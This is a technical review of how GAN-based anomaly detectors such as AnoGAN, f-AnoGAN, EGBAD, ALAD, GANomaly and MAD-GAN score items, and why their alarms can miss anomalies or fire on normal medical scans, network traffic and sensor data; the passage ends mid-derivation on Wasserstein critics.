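# Reliability of GAN-based anomaly detectors in medicine, intrusion detection and system health monitoring

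## What a GAN-based anomaly detector is and what counts as an error

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial data, and the discriminator tells real training data from the generator's output. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design, which became best known for producing realistic artificial images. A GAN-based anomaly detector is trained only on normal data, such as scans of healthy people, ordinary network traffic or readings from a machine in good order. It then scores new items by how badly they fit that data and raises an alarm when a score passes a set limit.

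Researchers have proposed GAN-based anomaly detectors for medicine, for intrusion detection on computer networks and for monitoring the health of industrial systems. In all three fields, a missed event can do serious harm, and frequent false alarms can make a detector useless even if it misses nothing. How far the alarms can be trusted depends first on what the GAN's neural networks learn in training.

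### The two networks and their objective

The generator, written G, takes a latent code z (a short list of random numbers) and returns one data item, G(z). The discriminator, D, takes an item x and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the training data and not from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police: competition improves both until the forged notes pass for real ones. They wrote the contest as a single formula:

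$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here p_data is the distribution of the real training items, p_z is the fixed distribution that supplies the latent codes, and 𝔼 is an average over items drawn from the distribution written beneath it. Training adjusts D to raise the value V and adjusts G to lower it. The first term is high when D gives real items numbers near 1, and the second is high when D gives generated items numbers near 0. G appears only in the second term, so the generator never receives real items and improves only through the discriminator's response to its output.

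In practice, the training program updates D and G in turn. It draws a batch of latent codes and a batch of real items and shifts D's parameters slightly in the direction that raises V, then draws fresh codes and shifts G's parameters in the direction that lowers V. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step for each generator step, which requires the least computation. Early in training, the generated items are so crude that D rejects them with near certainty, and log(1 − D(G(z))) barely changes when G does. They therefore trained G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which leads to the same end point but gives a much stronger signal at the start.

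That end point has an exact description. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where p_g is the distribution of the generator's output. Against this best discriminator, V reaches its minimum, −log 4, only when p_g equals p_data. At that equilibrium the artificial items follow the same distribution as the real ones, and D returns 1/2 for every item. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at each step. Real networks satisfy neither assumption, and Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that theory gives no guarantee for them. They also warned of a failure now known as mode collapse, in which the generator maps too many latent codes to the same output and loses the variety of the training data. A detector built on such a generator has a gap in its picture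 of what is normal.

A GAN can generate new items, but it has no explicit formula for p_g(x), so it can't directly provide the probability of a given scan or sensor reading. To measure how unusual an item is, a developer must build a score from the two networks' outputs.

### Training on normal data alone

An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples of both normal and abnormal cases, but in these domains abnormal examples are hard to collect. Sabuhi, Bezemer and colleagues (2021), in *Applications of Generative Adversarial Networks in Anomaly Detection*, explain that anomalous behaviour is usually costly or dangerous for the system concerned, so few records of it exist. In medicine, labelling is also difficult. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, point out that rare diseases and early lesions make up a very small share of clinical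 images, that expert clinicians must outline or grade them by hand, and that their judgements vary.

The other difficulty is that anomalies vary. Mahé, Bannier and colleagues (2025) note in *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* that a classifier trained on known diseases may perform worse when a new patient's condition is not one of them. A model can instead be trained only on normal scans, which hospitals accumulate through routine examinations. Training on normal data requires no list of what can go wrong, so in principle the model can flag a disease or an attack that nobody has yet labelled.

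The price is that such a detector responds to what is unusual, which is not the same as what is harmful. Alves, Pinho and Gouveia (2026), in *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning*, distinguish anomalies from novelties, which are previously unseen but potentially normal observations, and from outliers, which are merely rare. A patient with odd but harmless anatomy is a novelty in this sense, and so is a plant running for the first time at a new load. Nothing in normal-only training separates these from real trouble. (The literature has no settled name for the arrangement. Sabuhi and colleagues class it as semi-supervised, because someone has to vouch that the training items are normal; most medical authors call it unsupervised, because it uses no labelled anomalies.)

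A GAN trained this way yields two scores. The first is reconstruction error, the difference between an item and the closest normal-looking version that the model produces. The second is the discriminator's estimate of how much the item differs from real training data. AnoGAN, which Thomas Schlegl and colleagues published in 2017 as the first detector of this type, combines the two in a weighted sum. Di Mattia, Galeone and colleagues note in *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection* (2019) that this sum has no upper limit and is not a probability, so a score of 40 means little without the scores of known normal items for comparison. The detector flags any item that scores above a threshold.

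In some systems with "GAN" in their name, the GAN only generates extra examples, usually of the scarce abnormal class, to enlarge the dataset used to train an ordinary classifier. Sabuhi and colleagues call these systems GAN-assisted and reserve "GAN-based" for detectors that score items with what the GAN has learned. A GAN-assisted system no longer uses the GAN when it checks real items, so the reliability of its alarms depends on the classifier. The benefit of the artificial examples tends to be small. In one study of cardiovascular abnormalities that the review cites, they raised test accuracy from 81.93% to 84.19%, while conventional ways of enlarging the dataset reached 83.12%. This report does not cover GAN-assisted systems, although published reviews often count them together with GAN-based ones.

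### Misses, false alarms and the measures built on them

A detector can make two kinds of error. A miss is a real anomaly that raises no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm on a normal item. The usual performance measures all derive from counts of these errors. Suppose, for example, that a detector scores 1,000 items, of which 50 are real anomalies.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
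| Real anomaly | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Normal item | 95 (false alarms) | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real anomalies that raise an alarm, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of normal items that raise no alarm, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real anomalies, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Someone answering the alarms would therefore find about seven in ten to be false, despite the detector's respectable sensitivity and specificity. Precision is low because prevalence, the share of all items that are real anomalies, is only 5% in the example. If anomalies were rarer, the same detector's precision would be lower still. Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, is also a poor guide when anomalies are rare. This detector's accuracy is 89.5%, while a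 device that never raised an alarm would reach 95%.

F1 condenses precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = 2 \times \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 for the table is 0.43. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP), where TP is the number of detected anomalies, FN the number of misses and FP the number of false alarms, so it weights misses and false alarms equally. A second detector with 37 false alarms would have the same F1 even if it caught only 24 of the 50 anomalies, missing 26 where the first missed 10.

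All of these measures are calculated at a single threshold, whereas the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) covers every threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of normal items that raise an alarm as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC cannot be calculated from the table, which does not record the scores. From the counts, we know only that the anomaly scores higher in 72% of the 47,500 possible pairs of one anomaly and one normal item, and lower in 2%. The order of the other pairs is unknown, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98. A user also cannot work out from AUROC alone how many misses or false alarms to expect. Alves and colleagues add that when normal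 items greatly outnumber anomalies, even many false alarms amount to a small share of the normal items, which makes AUROC less sensitive to these errors. They regard the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) as generally more informative for rare events.

All of these figures also depend on what counts as an item. Studies of brain scans compute them per voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), per slice or per patient, and Mahé and colleagues warn that values from different levels are not comparable. If a detector marks only half of a tumour, it misses half of the abnormal voxels, but the patient still counts as detected. In sensor data, an item may be a single moment or a whole window of time.

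### What each error costs

The measures count all errors equally, although some do more harm than others. If a detector misses bleeding in the brain on a scan, the patient may be left waiting while the chance to treat the bleed shrinks. A false alarm on a healthy scan takes up a radiologist's time and may lead to a further examination and some days of worry. That is usually less harmful for one patient than a missed bleed, but in a screening programme it happens repeatedly.

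In intrusion detection, false alarms can lead to missed attacks. Each one takes time to check and makes analysts less likely to act on the next alert. After working through a long queue of false alarms, an analyst may dismiss a real alert. The table would count that alert as a success, even though the intruder is still in the network and the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its systems are at risk.

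In industrial monitoring, a single false alarm can be expensive. If an operator shuts down a healthy plant, production stops until engineers establish that nothing is wrong. A miss lets wear or damage grow until, as Sabuhi and colleagues describe it, the fault costs revenue or endangers lives. Of the two detectors with equal F1, a hospital that can provide second readings might choose the one with 10 misses and 95 false alarms, while a plant manager might well prefer the other.

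### The early field, and how much of it still uses GANs

Sabuhi and colleagues give the fullest account of early research on these detectors. They searched four digital libraries on 3 June 2020, found 362 records and kept 128 papers, published between 2017 and early 2020. Medicine was the largest application with 24 papers (19%), ahead of video surveillance with 19 (15%) and intrusion detection with 17 (13%). System health monitoring had 10. In their listing, 94 papers used the GAN to learn what data look like, nearly always from normal data alone, and 34 used it to produce extra training examples.

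The review also shows that the early evidence was thin. The most common measure of detection was AUROC, used in 68 papers (53%), which does not fix a threshold. Half of the work concerned images and only 7% concerned time series, the form of most plant and spacecraft data. Only 27 papers evaluated the quality of their generator's output, almost all of them on images or video. The other 101 gave no such evidence that the GAN had captured the normal data it used as a reference. The review included only papers that tested their method on at least one real dataset, but this is a much weaker test than a trial in a hospital or a control room.

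GANs have since become less common, though no recent survey gives their share of anomaly detection as a whole. The clearest count is for brain imaging, where Mahé and colleagues found 33 studies of generative detectors that appeared between January 2018 and 17 December 2025. Only 4 of them (12%) used GANs. Eleven used diffusion models, which produce a normal-looking image by removing noise step by step, and 18 used autoencoders or variational autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it. In medical imaging more widely, Liu and colleagues place GANs among the early deep-learning methods and describe a later shift towards detectors that compare features from pretrained networks and, most recently, towards large general-purpose models.

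Work on sensor data has moved in a similar direction. Alves and colleagues report that researchers are converging on reconstruction methods and on Transformers, the network design behind today's language models. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, counted publications from 2015 to 2025 and found that methods built on large language models had grown fastest since 2024.

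## How reconstruction error is scored and why it fails in both directions

To compute a reconstruction error, a detector needs a normal-looking version of the item it is checking, which a GAN does not directly provide. The generator turns a latent code into an item, but the original design includes no mapping from an item back to the code that would produce it. AnoGAN and four of its successors (f-AnoGAN, EGBAD, ALAD and GANomaly) differ in how they obtain the reconstruction and in what they then compare.

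### From an item to a score

AnoGAN finds the code by searching for it. Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, worked with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images the layers of the retina in cross-section. They trained a GAN on a million patches of 64 × 64 pixels from 270 OCT scans of healthy subjects, then froze both networks. To check a new patch x, the program draws a random code z and generates G(z). It calculates how a small change to each number in the code would alter the mismatch between G(z) and x, shifts the code in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and repeats this step 500 times. The mismatch has two parts:

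$$L_R(z) = \sum |x - G(z)| \qquad\qquad L_D(z) = \sum |f(x) - f(G(z))|$$

The first part is the pixel error, the sum of the absolute differences between the two images. In the second, f(x) stands for the outputs of an intermediate layer of the discriminator. These numbers, known as features, describe patterns in the image rather than single pixels. The anomaly score is a weighted sum of the two parts at the last code of the search:

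$$A(x) = (1-\lambda)\,L_R(z_{500}) + \lambda\,L_D(z_{500})$$

Schlegl and colleagues set λ to 0.1, a value they had found in earlier experiments on a face dataset. The score uses the discriminator's features but not its estimate of whether x is real. The differences at each pixel also map where the anomaly lies in the patch.

The program must repeat this search for every item. Di Mattia and colleagues re-implemented several of these detectors in 2019 but left AnoGAN out of their tests because 500 steps per image would have taken too long. Later designs replace the search with an encoder, a network that maps an item to a code in one step.

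The direct successor is f-AnoGAN, which Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2019), in *f-AnoGAN*, built on a Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator is a critic with an unbounded score. Training has two stages, as Han, Chen and Liu (2021), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, explain. The generator and critic train first. The developer then freezes them and trains an encoder E to choose codes from which the generator reproduces normal images. The score adds a pixel error and a feature error, both squared:

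$$A(x) = \lVert x - G(E(x)) \rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert f(x) - f(G(E(x))) \rVert^2$$

Developers usually choose the weight β by experiment. Researchers still use the method as a baseline. For example, *Anatomy-Aware Unsupervised Detection and Localization of Retinal Abnormalities in Optical Coherence Tomography* (2026) compares a new detector with this method and others.

EGBAD trains the encoder together with the other two networks. Zenati, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection*, used a bidirectional GAN, whose discriminator receives pairs. Each pair is either a real item with the code the encoder gave it, or a generated item with the code it came from. The discriminator can no longer tell the two kinds of pair apart once the encoder and the generator have become inverses of each other. The score is

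$$A(x) = \alpha\,\lVert x - G(E(x)) \rVert_1 + (1-\alpha)\,L_D(x)$$

with α = 0.9, where the subscript 1 marks a sum of absolute differences. L_D is either a feature error, as in AnoGAN, or a penalty based on the discriminator's own output. In their tests, EGBAD scored items roughly 660 to 950 times faster than AnoGAN.

The same group soon published a revised design, ALAD. Zenati, Romain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection*, point out that bidirectional training often stops short of its theoretical solution, so that G(E(x)) can differ from x even for a normal item. ALAD therefore adds two discriminators. One learns to tell the pair (x, x) from the pair (x, G(E(x))), which pushes reconstructions towards their originals, and the other does the same for codes. The score uses the features of the first, written f_xx:

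$$A(x) = \lVert f_{xx}(x, x) - f_{xx}(x, G(E(x))) \rVert_1$$

Zenati and colleagues dropped pixel error from the score. They considered it unreliable because two images with similar content can differ greatly pixel by pixel.

GANomaly compares codes. In the design of Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2018), in *GANomaly*, the generator is itself an autoencoder: an encoder G_E compresses the item to a code, and a decoder rebuilds the item from it. A second encoder, E, then compresses the rebuilt item G(x). The score is the distance between the two codes:

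$$A(x) = \lVert G_E(x) - E(G(x)) \rVert_1$$

The idea is that the first code keeps traces of an anomaly that the decoder cannot reproduce, so the second code lacks them. Di Mattia and colleagues warn that the two codes can lie far apart even when the rebuilt image looks almost identical to the input, and that the reverse can also happen. In the first case, an operator who checks the image to find out why the alarm went off may see nothing unusual. Akcay and colleagues also rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest scores in the test set. The rescaled scores look like probabilities but are not, and a single extreme item changes the score of every other item.

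### The assumption that the five scores share

All five detectors depend on the assumption that a model trained on normal data can reproduce normal items but not anomalies. In *MedIAnomaly*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared thirty detectors on seven medical datasets and found that this assumption does not always hold and that nobody has yet solved the problem. An anomaly that the model reproduces has a small error, so the detector misses it, while a normal item that the model reproduces badly has a large error and raises a false alarm.

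GAN theory supports the assumption less than one might expect. At the ideal equilibrium, the generator's output follows the same distribution as the normal data, so a randomly drawn code almost never produces an anomaly. But reconstruction searches for any code whose output is close to x, however rarely training would have drawn that code. Reconstruction error therefore measures the distance from x to the nearest output the generator can produce, rather than how probable x is among normal items.

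The difference matters most when normal data fall into separate groups, such as the traffic of two unrelated network services. A generator is a continuous function, and its input codes usually fill one unbroken region, so its outputs also form one unbroken set. Codes between those of the two groups must therefore produce something in between. If an attack's traffic blends features of both services, the generator could reconstruct it with little error, even though no normal connection looks like it. In AnoGAN, the search might also reach codes outside the range used in training. No term in the formula directly prevents this, and only the feature error, with its weight of 0.1, pulls the output back towards realistic images.

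### Misses: when the model reproduces the anomaly

Akcay and colleagues, who designed GANomaly, met this problem in their own experiments. They trained the model on nine of the ten handwritten digits and treated the 2s as anomalies. They expected it to fail to reproduce the 2s, but it reproduced them. They attributed this to the simplicity of the dataset, from which the model had learned enough to produce digits it had never seen, and argued that the distance between the codes was still large enough for detection. On X-ray images of baggage, the same design failed to reproduce weapons, as intended.

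ALAD had similar trouble with photographs of house numbers. When the normal digit was 3, Zenati and colleagues found that the model reconstructed other digits such as 2 and 5 fairly well, although the results tended to look like 3s. A model trained on cars did the same with trucks and ships. In both cases, the anomaly was so similar to the closest normal item that the reconstruction error was small. This is a concern for medicine, because early disease is often the anomaly that most resembles healthy tissue.

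Schlegl and colleagues ran a more controlled test, keeping AnoGAN's scoring rule but replacing the generator with an autoencoder that also trained against a discriminator. AUROC on retinal patches fell from 0.89 to 0.73, and they observed that the autoencoder adapted too readily to anomalous images. This is probably because an autoencoder is trained to copy its input, whereas AnoGAN's generator never receives an input image. The result is some evidence that a plain GAN is less likely to miss anomalies in this way, though the test patches came from only 20 patients' scans and showed one type of disease.

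That protection has limits. On microscope images of tissue, Cai and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.37 for a basic autoencoder and 0.43 for f-AnoGAN. Both detectors did worse than guessing because they tended to give healthy tissue higher scores than tumour tissue, the opposite of what the method assumes.

### False alarms: when the model fails on normal items

Mode collapse, in which the generator loses part of the variety of its training data, causes repeated false alarms on the same normal cases. Suppose that one healthy retina in fifty has an unusual but harmless shape that the generator no longer produces. For a person with such a retina, the closest image the generator can produce shows the ordinary shape, and the difference counts as reconstruction error. A second scan would not help, because the generator still cannot produce the unusual shape. The developer may not notice the problem,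 because images from a collapsed generator can look convincing individually and, if the missing group is small, the average error on normal data hardly changes.

In AnoGAN, a normal item can also score high because the search stops at step 500 and the mismatch at that point becomes the score, even if it was still falling. The search can also settle on a code that no small change improves, although a much better one exists elsewhere. Schlegl and colleagues note that the pixel error of a normal image is zero only if both the generator and the mapping to codes are perfect. Because each search starts from a random code, the same scan may get different scores on two runs. A developer could run several searches and keep the best result, but that multiplies the computing time and also gives anomalies more chances of a close match. An encoder removes the random variation but not the error, since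 a single pass gives only an approximate code.

Fine detail is probably the most common source of error on normal items. Cai and colleagues consider some error on normal regions inevitable in any network of finite size. They cite 2020 work by Mao and colleagues, which found high errors near boundaries and other sharp details, and 2022 work by Meissen and colleagues, which showed that such errors can exceed the error on a lesion of moderate brightness. The second finding is more troubling because it holds even if the model removes the lesion from its reconstruction perfectly. A detector can meet the shared assumption on the lesion and still miss it among the errors elsewhere.

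Small differences in error can be enough to make the score fail. Suppose a model normally leaves an error of 0.03 on each healthy pixel, in images of 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels (the size of AnoGAN's patches) with brightness from 0 to 1. One patient has a lesion of 20 pixels, and the error on each of them is 0.2. Another patient is healthy, but the scan is slightly grainier, which raises the error on every pixel to 0.035.

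| Scan | Sum of squared errors | Sum of absolute errors |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, error 0.03 | 3.69 | 122.9 |
| Same scan with a 20-pixel lesion | 4.47 | 126.3 |
| Healthy, error 0.035 | 5.02 | 143.4 |

The lesion contributes 20 × 0.2² = 0.8 to the squared error. The extra grain adds 4,096 × (0.035² − 0.03²), or about 1.3, so the grainy healthy scan scores higher than the diseased one. Any threshold low enough to catch the lesion also flags the healthy scan. A lesion with the same error per pixel would have to cover at least 35 pixels to score higher than the grainy scan. With absolute errors, which AnoGAN and EGBAD use, it would have to cover 121 pixels, because absolute errors don't give a few large errors the extra weight that squaring does.

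The lesion would still be easy to see on the map of pixel errors, at 0.2 against a background of 0.03, so a score based on the worst region instead of the whole image would rank these patients correctly. But real errors are less even than those in the example. They are concentrated at boundaries, where a few healthy pixels may also reach 0.2, and a worst-region score would then flag those pixels.

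### What experiments on autoencoders show

The most systematic evidence on when reconstruction fails comes from studies of autoencoders, which are easier to train than GANs and have fewer parts to vary. Cai and colleagues changed only the length of one autoencoder's latent code. The table gives the resulting AUROC for four of their datasets.

| Numbers in the code | Chest X-rays (lung opacity) | Retinal photographs (glaucoma) | Brain MRI (tumours) | Skin images (other lesions among moles) |
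|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.760 | 0.865 | 0.758 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.751 | 0.871 | 0.755 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.745 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.833 | 0.708 | 0.678 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.684 | 0.366 | 0.610 |

A long code has room for the details of an anomaly, which the decoder can then rebuild. A shorter code has less room for them, and on chest X-rays and retinal photographs detection improves until the code is down to four numbers. Codes shorter than that cannot represent the differences among healthy people, and errors on normal images begin to hide the anomalies. The best length depends on the data. For brain scans it is about 32 numbers, which Cai and colleagues attribute to greater variation among the normal images.

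The skin images do not fit this pattern, since longer codes helped. Cai and colleagues suggest that the type of anomaly explains this. A lung opacity is a local change in an otherwise normal image, but in the skin dataset the entire anomalous image belongs to a different category. Such images may be so far from normal that the model cannot reconstruct them even with a long code, although the long code improves its reconstruction of normal images. They could not confirm this on the tissue images, their other dataset with this type of anomaly, because the autoencoder failed there at every code length.

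A more faithful reconstruction does not always make a better detector. A diffusion model that used ordinary Gaussian noise gave the most faithful reconstructions in the comparison but had the poorest detection performance overall, because it reproduced lesions as accurately as healthy tissue. Detection depends on the difference between the errors on normal and abnormal regions, and a model can reduce both errors without widening that difference. The tissue images were a partial exception. Among detectors that did not use features from networks pretrained on photographs, the three best on these images all gave highly faithful reconstructions. Fidelity probably helped there because tumour cells differ from healthy ones in small details of shape.

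According to a 2024 information-theoretic analysis cited by Cai and colleagues, the entropy of the latent codes (roughly, the amount of information they carry) should match that of the normal data. A model with too little entropy in its codes cannot describe normal variation, while too much leaves it capacity for anomalies. This agrees well with the table, but the analysis offers no way to measure the entropy, so developers cannot yet use it to choose the code's length.

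The argument about fine detail applies fully to GANs, because a generator of finite size also leaves errors on healthy tissue, and mode collapse and inexact codes add to them. The argument about code length applies directly to GANomaly, whose generator is an autoencoder. It applies less strongly to AnoGAN and f-AnoGAN, because their generators learn from random codes and are not trained to copy their input. A longer code therefore does not automatically carry the details of an anomaly, though it does give a search or an encoder more freedom to find a close match. The entropy result concerns autoencoders, and extending it to a generator whose codes follow a fixed distribution would need a separate proof.

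### Repairs and what they cost

Most proposed repairs change either how the error is measured or the task the model trains on. Cai and colleagues tested the main repairs on autoencoders and included f-AnoGAN and GANomaly only in their standard forms. Their results therefore show what a repair can do for reconstruction in general, and a GAN might gain more or less.

**Feature-space error.** A detector can compare features instead of pixels. Cai and colleagues replaced the pixel error of their basic autoencoder with a *perceptual loss*, the difference between the features that a network pretrained on everyday photographs extracts from the input and its reconstruction. AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.875 on chest X-rays and from 0.37 to 0.76 on the tissue images, but fell from 0.745 to 0.684 on skin images. Because features summarise neighbourhoods of pixels, the error maps blur the outlines of lesions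 and mark regions larger than the lesions. Healthy pixels also no longer have scores near zero, so a radiologist would have to judge whether one non-zero value is meaningfully higher than another, which is hard to do by eye without calibration.

AnoGAN, f-AnoGAN and ALAD already use features, but these come from a discriminator trained on the normal data, and their benefit is less certain. When Zenati and colleagues compared scores within the same trained ALAD model, the feature-based score gave an F1 of 0.950 on network traffic, against 0.939 for the better of two pixel-style errors, and varied much less from run to run. On the photographs of house numbers, it reached an AUROC of 0.575, against 0.583 for the simpler of the two errors. Schlegl and colleagues similarly found that pixel error alone gave good results in AnoGAN and that their additions improved them only slightly.

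**Uncertainty weighting.** If errors on healthy tissue occur in predictable places, a model can learn to discount them. The autoencoder that Mao and colleagues proposed predicts two values for each pixel i: its reconstructed brightness and an uncertainty, σ. The score divides the squared error by the square of the uncertainty:

$$A_i(x) = \frac{(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

During training, the loss adds log σ² to this ratio, which stops the model from lowering its loss simply by assigning high uncertainty to every pixel. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the method raised AUROC from 0.675 to 0.865 on chest X-rays and from 0.859 to 0.944 on brain tumours, without a pretrained network. However, it is less sensitive wherever the model predicts large errors. If σ is three times as large along the edge of an organ as elsewhere, a lesion on that edge needs three times the error to receive the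 same score. The method also located tumours less accurately on a second set of brain scans, where average precision for marking tumour pixels (a summary of the precision-recall curve) fell from 0.33 to 0.22.

**Masking and added noise.** A third approach is to damage the images during training and have the model restore them, so that it learns to replace damaged areas with normal tissue instead of copying them. Hiding small squares made almost no difference in the benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.680 on chest X-rays against 0.675 without it. Adding patches of coarse noise worked much better. A denoising network trained this way marked brain tumours more accurately than any other detector tested, with a best Dice score (the F1 computed over pixels) of 0.71 against 0.39 for the basic autoencoder. But it also scattered small false detections over healthy tissue, required about 70 times as much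 computation, and did worse than the basic autoencoder on glaucoma, at 0.716 against 0.790. Cai and colleagues attribute a similar weakness in diffusion models to the choice of noise, because the model removes anomalies that resemble the noise it trained on and may leave others in place. A developer who picks the noise is therefore guessing what the anomalies will look like, which training only on normal images was meant to avoid.

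**Several generators.** None of these changes restores normal variation that a generator has lost through mode collapse. To reduce this loss, Han and colleagues trained several generators and several discriminators together, pairing them at random at each step, and averaged the scores of all the pairs. Different generators are likely to miss different parts of the normal data, so together they cover more of it. On a standard set of small photographs, the average AUROC of f-AnoGAN rose from 0.611 to 0.685. On handwritten digits, AUROC rose from 0.699 to 0.943 when 1 was the anomaly but fell from 0.889 to 0.830 when 8 was. With three generators and three discriminators, each item needs nine scores, and the wider coverage may also let a generator reproduce some anomalies.

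Each repair also has settings to choose, such as the layer that supplies the features, the type of noise or the length of the code. The best values depend on the anomalies, but training only on normal data provides no anomalies for tuning them. According to Cai and colleagues, developers still find the best code length from test results, which requires labelled anomalies. Akcay and colleagues chose a code length of 100 for GANomaly by measuring how well it detected the digit 2. A hospital or plant without labelled anomalies would have to use settings that worked on someone else's.

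## What the discriminator's score measures

Reconstruction error depends on a search or an encoder to find a normal-looking version of each item. The discriminator instead scores the item itself by how likely it is to be real, so a low score could be used to flag an anomaly. But the discriminator learns only to separate normal data from the generator's output, and it receives no anomalies in training. Its score for an anomaly therefore depends on the generator as well as on the normal data.

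### A ratio, not a measure of rarity

The formula for the best possible discriminator makes this dependence exact. To derive it, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the GAN objective for a fixed generator as one integral over all possible items:

$$V(D,G) = \int \big[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x))\,\big]\,dx$$

A discriminator of unlimited capacity can take any value at each x without affecting its values elsewhere, so the integral is largest when the bracket is largest at every x. Write a for p_data(x), b for p_g(x) and y for D(x). The bracket becomes a log y + b log(1 − y), and its slope is a/y − b/(1 − y). The slope is zero when a(1 − y) = by, which gives y = a/(a + b), the formula stated earlier: D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)). Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, as a rearrangement shows:

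$$\log\frac{D^*(x)}{1 - D^*(x)} = \log p_{\text{data}}(x) - \log p_g(x)$$

The left side is the *logit*, the raw number that a discriminator usually computes before converting it to a value between 0 and 1. The logit depends equally on p_data and the generator's probability, whereas a measure of rarity would use only p_data. These invented cases show how the generator's probability can reverse the result.

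| Item | p_data | p_g | D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common normal item, generated at the right rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Common normal item, generated twice too often | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Anomaly that the generator almost never produces | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 0.999 |
| Anomaly that the generator produces too often | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |

The two anomalies are equally rare among normal data. The detector flags the one that the generator happens to produce too often, but scores the other as more likely to be real than any of the normal items.

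The same property can also prevent false alarms. If mode collapse has removed an unusual but healthy retina from the generator's output, p_g is close to zero there and D* is close to 1, so the discriminator's score raises no alarm, whereas reconstruction error would. A low p_g therefore prevents alarms for both harmless and dangerous rare cases.

If the generator is perfect, the formula gives D* = 1/2 wherever normal data occur, so the score cannot rank common items above rare ones. Where neither normal nor generated data fall, the formula gives 0/0. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined there, because its value does not affect the objective. A real network still gives such an item a score, but that score depends on the network's architecture, starting weights and training time. An attack or a fault unlike anything in the training data is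 likely to fall in this region.

### Why "fake" does not mean "abnormal"

Some researchers nevertheless treat "fake" and "abnormal" as equivalent. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) designed *MAD-GAN* to detect cyberattacks on water plants by scoring sensor readings partly on the discriminator's output. They write that the trained discriminator can distinguish "fake (i.e. abnormal)" data from real, normal data with high sensitivity. But they also show that the generator's output, crude after 10 rounds of training, later matched the real readings almost perfectly. By then the "fake" data were nearly normal, so learning to reject them would have taught the discriminator little about attacks.

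The premise fits the early part of training better. *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) explains that the generator's first outputs are close to random, so the discriminator draws a wide boundary around the normal data. The boundary tightens as the outputs improve, and detection gets worse again as the discriminator's output approaches one half. This is consistent with the formula, because if p_g is spread evenly over all possible items, the ratio depends only on p_data, and the discriminator does measure rarity.

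A developer would therefore want to stop training at the right moment, but cannot identify it from normal data alone. In tests on surveillance video, Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Old is Gold*, found that the AUROC of a detector that used both networks could change substantially between two consecutive passes through the training data. Li and colleagues also saw large swings in recall from one round to the next. Picking the best round from such a curve requires labelled anomalies.

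MAD-GAN's score has a further problem in its published form:

$$\lambda\,\text{Res}(x) + (1-\lambda)\,D(x)$$

Res is the reconstruction error. An anomaly should raise Res and lower D, so the two terms move the score in opposite directions. Li and colleagues then compute the cross-entropy between this score and 1 and compare it with the threshold. If this cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the score, a lower D raises it, as it should, but a higher Res lowers it. *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?* (2018) gives a formula with consistent signs, which adds −log D(x) to the reconstruction error, each with its own weight.

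Changing what the generator produces can bring "fake" closer to "abnormal." *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) argues that a discriminator can detect only anomalies that resemble the generator's output during training, and quotes Goodfellow making a similar point. *Fence GAN* (Ngo, Winarto and colleagues, 2019) changes the training objective so that generated items settle at the boundary of the normal data instead of on top of them. *ALGAN* (2022) argues that an ordinary discriminator's boundary does not suit anomaly detection, and uses latent codes to create artificial anomalies for training. Both designs raise p_g just outside the normal region, which lowers D* there. They don't guarantee detection of anomalies farther out, where the generator still produces nothing.

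### A Wasserstein critic measures distance, up to a point

Training a Wasserstein GAN's critic maximises the difference between its average score on real items and its average score on generated ones. The scores have no fixed range, but the difference between any two items' scores can be no larger than the distance between the items (the 1-Lipschitz condition). Without this condition, the critic could increase the difference in averages without limit.

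Han and colleagues proved what the best critic looks like when the training set is a finite list of items x₁ to x_N. For every x that the generator can produce,

$$D^*(x) = \max_i \big[\,D^*(x_i) - \lVert x - x_i\rVert\,\big]$$

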